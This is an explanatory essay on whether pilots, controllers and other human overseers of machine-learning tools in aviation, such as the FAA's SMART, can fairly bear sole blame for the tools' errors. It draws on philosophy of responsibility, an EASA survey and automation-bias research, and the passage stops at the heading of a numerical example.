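# Whether human overseers can fairly bear sole responsibility for AI errors in aviation

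## Machine learning in aviation and the people who oversee it

Airlines, air traffic services and maintenance shops use machine-learning software to forecast congestion, suggest routes and find damage in photographs of engine parts. Engineers train this software on examples instead of writing out its rules one by one. In almost all of these uses, a human overseer checks the software's output and has the job of correcting it when it is wrong. The overseer may be a pilot, air traffic controller, dispatcher or maintenance engineer.

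Pilots have monitored autopilots for generations, and the rules about who is responsible for a flight developed around such machines. Machine learning changes the overseer's job because engineers make the software differently.

### Learned and programmed behaviour

Conventional automation follows rules that its engineers specified. To make an autopilot hold an altitude, they write a formula that sets how far the elevator moves for a given deviation from that altitude. They also specify when the autopilot disconnects, and testers check the code against these requirements. The system can still surprise pilots, for instance when a sensor gives a false reading or two modes interact unexpectedly. But after an incident, investigators can usually find the rule that produced the behaviour, and other pilots can be warned about it in a manual.

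Engineers build a machine-learning system from examples. For a tool that forecasts delays, these might be several years of traffic and weather records, together with the delays that followed. The engineers choose a general type of model with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on the examples, measures how far its forecasts are from the actual delays, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average error. It repeats this many times. The engineers then test the model on examples they held back from training. If it does well on these, its parameters work on average for conditions like those in the records.

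If a machine learning tool's training data include few cases of a runway closing during a thunderstorm, its forecast for such an afternoon may be badly off. No engineer wrote a rule that caused the error, but people made choices that led to it. Someone picked the data, someone decided which errors to penalise in training, and someone approved the tool for days unlike those in the data. These people may work for different organisations, and their choices may all have seemed reasonable at the time.

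The reasons behind an output are also hard to inspect. A pilot who wonders why the autopilot has started a descent can look at the mode display. But a large neural network (a common type of machine-learning model) produces its output through a long chain of arithmetic on its parameters, which is hard to interpret. Makers can add an explanation, such as a list of the inputs that most affected the result, but these explanations are approximate. An overseer therefore often has to judge the output against their own understanding of the situation, and a wrong output may look just like a right one.

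Machine-learning systems differ from conventional avionics partly in degree. Some conventional avionics is so complex that no single engineer understands all of it, and some small learned models are easy to understand. Machine-learning systems in aviation also generally don't keep learning after they enter service. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far covered models that finish learning before then, so an overseer can at least get used to one fixed version.

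### SMART and other current systems

The most prominent American example at the end of 2026 is Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). It is a tool of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States and runs the country's air traffic control. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. It forecasts where traffic will exceed the capacity of an airport or a stretch of airspace, and recommends changes to schedules or routes before the congestion builds. In a fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the FAA calls the tool a "planning layer" that works alongside its existing systems. The fact sheet attributes the forecasts to AI but does not specify how much of the software learned its behaviour from data.

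Air Space Intelligence, a software company, makes SMART. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes the two products in the company's contract. One is a new data system for the FAA's national command center, where managers balance traffic against capacity. The other is SMART, an enhancement within that system. The FAA complained that weather, airport capacity and other data are currently in separate systems, so controllers often have to work from numerous screens and spreadsheets.

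SMART went into limited use on September 21, 2026, for flights at the three large airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. On November 10, the FAA announced that it was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by then, according to the FAA, SMART had helped staff find better routes for 180 flights, or fewer than four a day since launch. On average, each of those flights saved 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel. These are the agency's own figures, and they measure efficiency, not how often a recommendation was poor or how often staff turned one down.

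*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes how several groups of people handle a recommendation before it affects a flight. FAA specialists at a SMART center in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center forwards them to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them. Controllers then handle the resulting traffic.

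The transportation secretary, the FAA and two of the project's three vendors have stressed that people stay in charge. Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, said in September that AI would come as "a slow roll into the airspace" and would give controllers information (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). He also distinguished the tools his department was considering from the advanced general-purpose models that have caused wider concern. At the launch of SMART, the FAA said that the tool does not control aircraft and that FAA staff must review its recommendations (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). E&E News' *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* reports that two vendors, Air Space Intelligence and the aerospace company Thales, said the technology would not take over the second-by-second decisions that keep air travel safe. The third, Palantir, declined to comment.

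These assurances leave some doubt about who makes the final decision. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) cites a New York Times report that controllers can follow or ignore the recommendations. In the accounts by Pope and Ryan, local managers decide, while controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. The difference matters for blame if, for example, a series of reroutes sends too many aircraft into one controller's sector on the same afternoon. In Pope and Ryan's accounts, that controller had no say in accepting the reroutes but still has to keep the aircraft apart.

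In an October 9 letter, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the rollout of SMART until it had answered questions about safety evaluations, staff training and oversight. They wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART would have to meet before it went nationwide. If the 90 days began at launch, forty remained at the time of the November announcement, which included no answers to the questions about testing and training. The controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026).

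SMART's mistakes would mostly be slow ones. A bad recommendation hours before departure costs fuel or crowds a sector, and controllers and pilots still have time to respond. Other systems sit closer to the aircraft or to the repair bench:

- **Dispatch, operational.** Alaska Airlines uses Flyways, from the same maker as SMART. Bret Peyton, who manages the airline's network operations control, said in Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that it suggests more efficient routes to dispatchers and does not decide the route. The airline puts the saving at roughly a million gallons of fuel a year.
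- **Maintenance, operational.** GE Aerospace supplies technicians with a tool that selects images of turbine blades during an internal engine inspection. The technician reviews the images and judges the damage. A crack in an image that the software passed over would be easier to miss.
- **Cockpit, on trial and not in airline service.** In a project that ended in 2020, Airbus flew an A350 test aircraft that taxied, took off and landed by means of cameras and image recognition, with test pilots on board. The company used about 450 flights just to collect video for the algorithms.

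The FAA has also begun to use machine learning to search incident reports for risk areas, for example at airports that serve both aeroplanes and helicopters. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI was "not a surrogate for human expertise".

Overseers do not always know that they are working with AI systems. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in South Africa, the United States, Canada, Europe and elsewhere for her doctorate. She reports in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) that the controllers said they did not trust AI to do their work, yet none of them knew how their own operations already used it. She also describes the job changing from actively separating traffic to monitoring systems and stepping in when necessary.

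### EASA's levels of AI application

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts applications into three levels, according to how much of the work and authority stays with the human, and splits each level in two.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: assistance (augmentation) | Gathers and analyses information | Decides and acts, with full authority |
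| 1B: assistance (decision support) | Also supports the choice between options | Decides and acts, with full authority |
| 2A: human-AI teaming (cooperation) | Carries out decisions and actions under the human's direction | Directs and monitors, with full authority to take over |
| 2B: human-AI teaming (collaboration) | Decides and acts towards a goal it shares with the human | Supervises and shares the work, with partial authority |
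| 3A: advanced automation (safeguarded) | Decides and acts on its own | Can override, mainly in response to an alert |
| 3B: advanced automation (non-supervised) | Decides and acts with no possibility of override | Has no part in the operation |

The FAA does not use this scale, but SMART, as the agency describes it, would fall under level 1, as would Flyways. At that level nothing happens until a person acts, so an overseer errs by accepting bad advice. From level 2 upwards the system can act by itself, and the overseer errs by failing to interrupt it. Interrupting it requires noticing a problem in time, often in a process that has run well for months. At level 3A the overseer depends largely on the alert, and has little to go on if the system is wrong and no alert sounds.

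Nearly all applications in service today belong at the bottom of the table. EASA created the scale because it expects applications to move up it. It has since proposed rules on AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act.

### Who has the final authority

The law on who is responsible for a flight predates the use of machine learning in aviation. Under section 91.3 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 91.3), the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. The international version is in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the rules of the air issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. It makes the pilot in command responsible for operating the aircraft according to those rules "whether manipulating the controls or not", and gives that pilot final authority over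 the aircraft while in command.

The words about manipulating the controls mean that a captain who hands the flying to a copilot or an autopilot is still responsible, and neither text makes an exception for a machine's errors. Both texts also give the pilot in command authority to match that responsibility, by allowing the pilot to break the ordinary rules in an emergency as far as safety requires. Pilots' associations want the crew to keep that final authority as automation advances.

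No single sentence quite like this one covers controllers, but their position is similar. ICAO's Annex 11, on air traffic services, lists preventing collisions between aircraft as the first objective of those services. In practice, controllers must keep the aircraft in their airspace at least a minimum distance apart, and a failure to do so is called a loss of separation. The FAA has applied the same principle to SMART, stating in its fact sheet that controllers "remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated" and that the tool helps them do it.

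US rules for domestic airlines make the pilot in command and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning a flight before departure, which is when a tool like Flyways is used. Both are still individual overseers, and the rule does not mention the companies that develop the software.

### The four parties

Four parties influence what a machine-learning system does in aviation. The overseer monitors the system and is the last person able to correct it. The operating organisation (the airline or air navigation service provider) employs the overseer, uses the system, and sets the training, staffing and procedures. The maker designs the system or the aircraft that carries it, and usually knows most about the training data and the tests. The regulator approves the system or the organisation that uses it, and writes the rules that the others follow.

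With Flyways, a different party fills each of the four roles: an Alaska Airlines dispatcher is the overseer, the airline is the operator, Air Space Intelligence is the developer and the FAA is the regulator. With SMART, the FAA is both operator and regulator, because it runs American air traffic control and also regulates it. Most European countries keep the regulator and the air navigation provider separate. The overseer's role in SMART is shared among the specialists in Washington, the command center, the local managers and the controllers.

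Of the four, only the overseer is present when the error happens, and only the overseer has final authority under the rules. The other three made their decisions months or years earlier. Is it fair for the overseer alone to answer for the result when a machine-learning system makes an error and the overseer does not stop it?

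## What it means to hold an overseer responsible, and when it is fair

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and people who disagree about whether an overseer is responsible for an error may be using different ones. The FAA gives controllers a duty when it states that they remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. If a newspaper calls a controller responsible for a collision, however, most readers take this to mean that the controller deserves blame. But a collision can happen even when the controller has done everything the duty requires.

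### Five senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to show the different meanings of "responsible". The captain's job made him responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he drank heavily every night and the ship sank, so he was responsible for its loss, though he always said that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors thought him sane, and therefore responsible for his actions. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, a civil court held him responsible for the lives and property lost, and he is morally responsible for many deaths.

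Hart distinguished four kinds of responsibility, which Karin Boxer explains in a chapter of Pulman's essay collection *Hart on Responsibility*. Role-responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Causal responsibility means having caused something, as a person or a storm can. Liability-responsibility means being open to punishment, a claim for compensation or moral blame. Capacity-responsibility is the ability to understand what one is doing and to control it.

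Nobody seriously doubts that licensed pilots and controllers have the capacity. Liability-responsibility must be divided further, because blame, legal penalties and the job of explaining what happened can fall on different parties. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argued that Hart focused too much on blame and too little on people's ability to answer for themselves. Someone who has to answer "Why did you do that?" may give a good justification.

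The table applies these five senses of responsibility to a case in which two aircraft came too close together. The sector's controller was using a machine-learning system that recommends routes.

| Sense | Example | What "solely responsible" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | The controller accepted a route that put the two aircraft in conflict | No other person, machine or event contributed |
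| Having a duty | The controller on shift must keep the aircraft in the sector apart | No one else has that task |
| Being blameworthy | The controller noticed a conflict alert and ignored it to finish a private conversation | No one else was at fault |
| Being accountable | The service provider must explain the event to the regulator and correct what went wrong | No one else has to explain it or face consequences |
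| Being liable | An airline must compensate injured passengers, in some cases without proof that it was at fault | No one else has to pay or bear a penalty |

Duties are commonly assigned to one person alone, and there are good safety reasons for this. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies Hart's senses of responsibility to AI in safety-critical systems, lists ways that assigning duties can fail: no one has the duty, two parties both have it, or the person who has it hasn't been told. SMART may already have this kind of problem, since accounts differ on whether local managers or controllers have the final say over a recommendation. Giving the oversight duty to one named person avoids the confusion, but it does not settle who is to blame afterwards. An airline can make one engineer the only inspector of an engine, and that engineer can work carefully and still miss a crack that the equipment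 could not show.

Sole causation, by contrast, is very rare. A loss of separation usually has many causes. The software's output may be one of them, but that does not make the software blameworthy. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), which also builds on Hart, treats AI systems as neither legal persons nor moral agents. On that view, they can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. So "the AI was responsible" can be true if it means that the AI was a cause, but any blame has to go to people or organisations.

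The US rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for a flight gives the pilot a duty, but does not state that the pilot alone is to blame after an accident.

### Control, knowledge and fair opportunity

In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, Hart listed conditions under which criminal law usually excuses a person, including being unconscious, mistaken about what their movements would do, under threat, or mentally ill in certain ways. Hart thought it unfair to punish people in these conditions, even for breaking a law that has little to do with morality, because they did not act voluntarily. He compared these excuses with the grounds on which courts set aside a will or a contract. In both areas, the law makes a person's legal position depend on their choices. Hart acknowledged strict liability as an exception, under which a shop that sells adulterated milk may be fined however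 careful it was.

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace also bases responsibility on fairness. In his account, it is fair to hold people responsible if they can grasp moral reasons and control their behaviour accordingly. Very young children lack that power, which exempts them from blame in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* contrasts such exemptions with excuses, which clear a person of blame on a particular occasion without changing their general standing. An overseer who objects to being blamed is offering an excuse, since a fully competent pilot can still have had no real chance to stop a particular error.

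In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) argue that blame requires both a competent person and a situation that leaves the person enough control. Both are part of having a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. They add that moral philosophers tend to concentrate on people's capacities and neglect their situations. For overseers, the dispute is nearly always about the situation, specifically what control, knowledge and opportunity they had.

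**Control.** It is fair to hold an overseer responsible for an outcome only if they could have affected it. This condition rests on the principle that "ought implies can", often traced to Immanuel Kant, which means that a person has an obligation to do something only if they can do it. If a pilot has two seconds to counter a fault that takes five seconds to diagnose, the pilot has no obligation to counter it in time, so failing to do so breaches no obligation.

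Inability does not excuse people who brought it on themselves. Hart's captain was to blame for drinking, even if he was then too drunk to steer in the storm. The same goes for a controller who skipped the training on a new system and then could not recognise its errors.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised a deeper objection in 1969. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to make him do it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Philosophers still disagree about whether the example works, but it has a parallel in air traffic control. Suppose a controller notices a warning and ignores it out of laziness. The radio has failed without the controller knowing, so no instruction would have reached the aircraft. The controller could not have prevented the loss of separation, but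 still deserves blame for ignoring the warning. Inability is a much better excuse for an overseer who tried to stop an error, or would have tried, than for one who didn't bother.

It is fair to hold an overseer responsible only if they knew that something was wrong or were in a position to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. A dispatcher who accepts a bad route that looks just like many good ones has similarly little reason to suspect a problem.

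Ignorance can also be negligent, when people fail to notice what they should have. Greenberg's *What does it say about me?* discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people are responsible for what results when their powers of rational agency work, or fail to work, within their "domain of secure competence". A controller is responsible for failing to spot two converging aircraft on a radar display, because that task is within the controller's domain, but judging whether a neural network's training data included enough thunderstorms is outside it.

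Brink and Nelkin would count knowledge as part of a fair opportunity. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that Brink's theory cannot account for cases in which people do not know they are doing wrong. Listing knowledge separately avoids the need to settle that dispute.

An overseer may have some control and some of the relevant information but lack a fair opportunity to use them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who handles three hundred proposals a day from an AI system. In an eight-hour shift with no breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each. The reviewer could catch any one bad proposal by spending an hour on it, but doesn't have an hour for every proposal. Workload, fatigue and pressure to keep traffic moving similarly reduce a controller's opportunity to catch errors. The reduction is a matter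 of degree, so an overseer may deserve some blame but less than the outcome suggests.

People's feelings of responsibility follow these conditions only roughly. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten emergencies. They had up to seven seconds each time to choose an action. The display showed six, but for some groups a simulated AI blocked all but four, two or one. At the end, participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did. Those with two, four or six did not differ significantly from one another.

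In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash, so participants with six options were as unable to prevent it as those with one. Yet participants with more options felt more responsible. They may have been thinking partly of earlier crashes, and they were online volunteers with no real aircraft at stake. Still, the result suggests that overseers may accept blame because they had options, even if none would have helped. It also complicates the design of safer systems, because participants with only one option made the most accurate decisions in the first nine emergencies.

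### Moral luck

If people deserve blame only for what they control, it is hard to explain why we blame them for how things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in the way. Most people blame that driver more, although the two were equally careless.

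Controllers can be lucky or unlucky in the same way. Suppose two of them accept a recommended route without making a check their procedures require. They differ only in the traffic they have that afternoon, but nothing happens in one sector, while in the other, two aircraft lose separation and an investigation follows.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that luck affects the outcomes of people's actions, the circumstances they face, their characters and the earlier causes of their choices. For instance, one controller may happen to work with a faulty version of the software that another never encounters. Nagel thought that if people couldn't be blamed for anything that depends on luck, they could be blamed for almost nothing.

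This is a problem for anyone who defends overseers by appealing to control. A strict control condition would excuse the overseer, but it would also excuse the engineers and managers, because their decisions turned out badly partly by chance. If defenders relax the condition to allow for luck, critics can reply that overseers should accept their bad luck like everyone else.

One solution is to separate what people are responsible for from how blameworthy they are. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman holds that a murderer is responsible for a death and a failed murderer is not, although the two may be equally blameworthy. By the same reasoning, the unlucky controller is responsible for a loss of separation as well as a skipped check, but deserves no more blame than the lucky one. Blame then depends on how overseers used the opportunities they had. This fits Brink and Nelkin's condition, which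 requires a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing but not freedom from all luck. Both controllers had that opportunity and missed it by skipping a check, whereas a controller who made every required check and was still misled by the system missed no such opportunity.

Overseers may feel terrible after an accident even if they did nothing wrong. Brink and Nelkin recall Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. Williams thought it appropriate for the driver to feel what he called agent-regret, which differs from guilt and from a bystander's horror. A controller's distress after a collision is therefore poor evidence that the controller was at fault.

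### The argument against blaming overseers alone

The argument that it is unfair to place the blame on overseers alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Blaming a person for a harm is fair only if the person had enough control, enough knowledge and a fair opportunity to avoid it.
2. Overseers of machine-learning systems often lack at least one of these for the errors that matter most.
3. Makers, operating organisations and regulators made the decisions that determined whether the overseer could succeed.
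4. So in those cases, it is unfair to blame overseers alone.

The conclusion is only about blame. Someone can accept it and still want the captain to have final authority, or want a particular party to pay compensation whoever was at fault.

Some philosophers would reject premise 1. Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart justified blame by its effects on future behaviour, so they could support blaming an unlucky overseer if it made others more careful. Critics object that this reasoning could also justify blaming people known to be innocent. The reasoning also gives no special reason to blame the overseer. Schlick thought responsibility lies where a motive to behave differently would work best. If penalising the maker would prevent more errors than disciplining a controller, his theory supports penalising the maker.

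Premise 2 is a factual claim, and its truth depends on how well people can monitor automated systems. It is also limited to what is "often" true, so the argument does not excuse an overseer who overlooks an obvious error with plenty of time to correct it.

Premise 3 is the easiest to support, because makers, operating organisations and regulators decide a system's design, staffing and approval before the overseer starts work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that when a reviewer who handles three hundred proposals a day approves a bad one, the approval is evidence that the oversight was badly designed. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an AI agent works for and the person who reviews its proposals.

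But someone can influence the overseer's chances without being at fault. A maker, for example, may test its system thoroughly and still miss a rare failure. Premise 1 applies to makers and managers as well as overseers, so in some cases no one may deserve blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and some treat it as a reason to keep the overseer responsible.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers a basis for accountability that does not require fault. The paper discusses AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as managing someone's correspondence, too quickly for a person to review each step. It argues that whoever sets such an agent to work must answer for what it does, because that person could have taken precautions beforehand. An airline has a similar opportunity when it sets staffing levels and procedures months before a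 flight. This is a good reason to make the airline explain an error and deal with the consequences, but it does not show that the airline deserves blame.

Premises 1 and 2 already imply that an overseer with no real chance to prevent an error deserves no blame for it. Premise 3 matters most when the overseer had some chance to prevent the error but other people's decisions had reduced that chance.

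Even an overseer who is careless and has no excuse is rarely the only party at fault. Suppose a controller ignores an alert that left several minutes to act. Investigators may then find that the system had produced dozens of false alerts that week, that controllers had complained, and that neither the service provider nor the maker had done anything about it. The provider and the maker would then also be to blame, but the controller would still be fully to blame for ignoring the alert, because one party's fault does not reduce another's.

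The weaker claim could be false in a particular case. A rested, well-trained pilot might knowingly disregard a clear and timely warning from a system that everyone else had designed, tested and managed properly. Blaming the pilot alone would then be fair. Accident investigations, not philosophy, must establish how rare such cases are.

### EASA's survey of aviation professionals

In an EASA survey, 231 aviation professionals who worked with AI systems or were affected by them said who should be held responsible for an AI system's error (Berlenga, 2025, *Ethics for AI in Aviation*). The survey ran for three weeks and closed in January 2024. About 80% of respondents worked in technical areas of the industry, and 17% worked for national aviation authorities. Most had more than ten years' experience.

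The survey presented eight imaginary situations. One is set in 2035 at a control centre for the upper airspace over Germany, where two human controllers used to handle each sector. An AI system called the Digital Executive has replaced one of them. It detects conflicts between aircraft, resolves them automatically and talks to pilots in a synthetic voice. The remaining controller, the planner, coordinates traffic into and out of the sector.

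EASA asked respondents to imagine being the planner in a scenario where the Digital Executive fails and causes a loss of separation. No one is hurt, but the centre has to report and investigate the event. Respondents then chose which one of five parties should be held responsible and, in a separate question, which one should be held accountable.

| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
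| Human planner | 12.6% (29) | 5.6% (13) |
| Air navigation service provider | 34.2% (79) | 39.0% (90) |
| Manufacturer of the Digital Executive | 14.7% (34) | 15.2% (35) |
| Designer of the Digital Executive | 22.9% (53) | 13.0% (30) |
| Approval or oversight authority | 15.6% (36) | 27.3% (63) |

The planner came last on both questions. The service provider came first on both, but its lead on responsibility depends on EASA having split the maker into two options, manufacturer and designer. Together, those two received 87 answers to the provider's 79. On accountability, the provider led their combined total by 90 to 65.

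The authority's share rose from 15.6% for responsibility to 27.3% for accountability, while the designer's fell from 22.9% to 13.0%. Respondents may have taken "responsible" to mean having caused the failure and "accountable" to mean having to answer for it. EASA gave no definitions beside the questions, so this is only a guess.

In their comments, several respondents wanted all the parties except the planner to share accountability. One would hold the planner accountable, but only if it was completely clear that the AI was there to aid the planner. Another objected to working with such a system for fear that "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine". Of the 231 respondents, 227 wanted regulation of accountability for highly automated and AI systems.

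These results give only limited support to the argument. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent pilots, controllers or the wider industry. They could name only one party on each question, so the results don't show how many would have divided the responsibility. They also had to imagine themselves as the planner, which gave them a reason to judge the planner leniently. Finally, the question attributed the loss of separation to the Digital Executive's failure.

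The biggest limitation is that the planner is more a teammate of the Digital Executive than its supervisor. In the scenario, the planner coordinates traffic and has no stated duty to check how the Digital Executive resolves conflicts. Professionals who excused this planner might more harshly judge a controller whose main job was to catch such errors.

Another scenario in the survey is closer to real oversight. A controller supervises an AI system that keeps aircraft apart by itself and needs human help about once a year. A cyberattack then disables the system in heavy traffic, and the controller has to take over. EASA asked respondents how comfortable they would be with their own skills in that situation, and 53% of those who answered said they would be uncomfortable. EASA did not ask who should be held responsible if the controller failed.

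## Whether overseers can catch a machine's errors

According to premise 2, overseers often lack the control, knowledge or opportunity to stop the errors that matter most. EASA's imagined controller, who must suddenly take over from a system that needs help about once a year, has one of the hardest versions of the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such jobs are hard for anyone. She was writing about conventional automation, mainly in industrial plants but with some examples from the flight deck.

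Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, but then leave people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The better the automation works, the less often people do those tasks, and the less prepared they are when they have to.

### Why monitoring is hard

Bainbridge, citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails, and people don't closely monitor an alarm that has worked for months. A traditional remedy is to make staff log the readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

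This limit applies to quiet displays. Controllers who separate aircraft themselves look at the radar constantly because the work requires it, and they notice odd things as they go. If software took over separating aircraft, they would lose that reason to look.

Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge wrote that a formerly expert worker who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced, because the fine timing of manual control deteriorates. Knowledge fades too, since people best remember what they use often. She also worried that later generations would never acquire the skills that early automated plants relied on, which staff had learned by running the plants by hand. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, raise the same worry about machine learning, citing among other evidence a 2025 study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies.

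When the overseer has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already. The job then calls for more skill and a lighter workload than usual, and the overseer is likely to have neither. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that plant workers might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An overseer who has to act at once doesn't have that time.

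Automation can hide a fault as it develops. An autopilot may compensate for ice building up on the wings, so the aircraft flies normally until the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects. Bainbridge advised designers to make automatic systems fail obviously.

Bainbridge pointed out that an organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The person can't follow the calculations in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". Checking a neural network is harder still, because it has no written rules to compare the result with.

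But checking a decision is often easier than making it. A controller who cannot find the most efficient routes for twenty aircraft may still see at a glance that two of them will pass too close together. Bainbridge's point applies best when the overseer has no independent way to recognise a bad result.

### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency behind two kinds of error by overseers. In an error of omission, the overseer misses a problem that the system fails to report, as when an engineer never examines a cracked turbine blade because the software did not select its picture. In an error of commission, the overseer follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it, as when a dispatcher accepts a route through a storm that is plainly visible on the weather chart.

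In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to track a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that prompted them to press the buttons. Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that the researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

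The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. For another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed these wrong instructions 65% of the time, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, compared with 84 for the others. An airline could therefore have good reason to introduce such an aid, because passengers would be safer on average, even though an overseer would be more likely to miss one of the aid's errors than someone who had never had the aid.

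The participants were students, and their aid was wrong 12 times in 100, which no one would accept in an airliner. But professionals can make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. Although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

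These pilots had the knowledge they needed and some opportunity to use it, so they are harder to excuse than a student whose aid stayed silent. But when nearly every trained person makes the same mistake in the same situation, the situation probably explains the mistake better than any one pilot's carelessness.

### Recent studies of controllers and automated aids

Comparable figures for professionals who oversee machine-learning systems are scarce, partly because they still have few such systems to oversee. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues wrote in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (January 2026) that no system then in use automated controllers' decisions. Existing tools predict flight paths and identify possible conflicts, but controllers work out what to do. They still do so with SMART, which came into use later that year.

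Researchers have therefore relied mostly on simulations, often with students. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated traffic with the help of conventional automation. For half, the automation only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by making one aircraft climb. Both versions failed on the same six of 30 conflicts.

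Students whose automation acted by itself took 12.1 seconds longer to fix a conflict that it had missed. At 510 knots, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the five-mile minimum separation used in the simulation. But these students didn't catch significantly fewer of the conflicts the automation missed.

Students caught fewer errors when their workload or fatigue was higher. For each point that workload rose above a student's own average on a ten-point scale, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict. The corresponding figure for fatigue was 1.40. Staffing and shift patterns, which the operating organisation controls, may therefore matter as much as the overseer's diligence.

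*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), another study of simulated air traffic control, concludes that a second, simpler aid could be useful when the main automation fails, but harmful if both fail at once. Two aids that depend on the same radar data would therefore be a poor combination, because faulty data could make both fail together.

Overseers can also miss gradual failures. A machine-learning system can become less accurate when traffic patterns change, even if the software doesn't. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* describes an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that became 5% or 10% less reliable without warning. Participants reported small losses of reliability less often if the aid had started out 90% reliable than if it had started at 75%.

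Developers often try to help overseers by adding explanations or showing how confident the model is. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, tested explanations with British controllers, who watched two experimental programs handle simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that had influenced each decision, which helped the controllers work out why some decisions were poor. In one case, they saw that one program, Hawk, had treated an aircraft as a risk to another although the faster one was gaining by only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing".

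The other program, Falcon, also displayed its plans for every aircraft, and one comment from the controllers was that this was "a lot to interpret". Hawk follows written rules and Falcon searches for the best set of flight paths, so neither learned its behaviour from data. The controllers were also watching closely so they could comment, which is quite different from working the fifth hour of an ordinary shift.

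Explanations can also lead people, even experts, to trust a system blindly. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a paper on AI support for pilots, reports this in its review of earlier research, which describes mixed results from explanations and confidence displays. Explanations may also affect novices and experts differently. Cartocci (2026) used brain recordings and questionnaires to study controllers working with explainable AI, and found that the less experienced ones reported a greater effect on their work.

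### A numerical example

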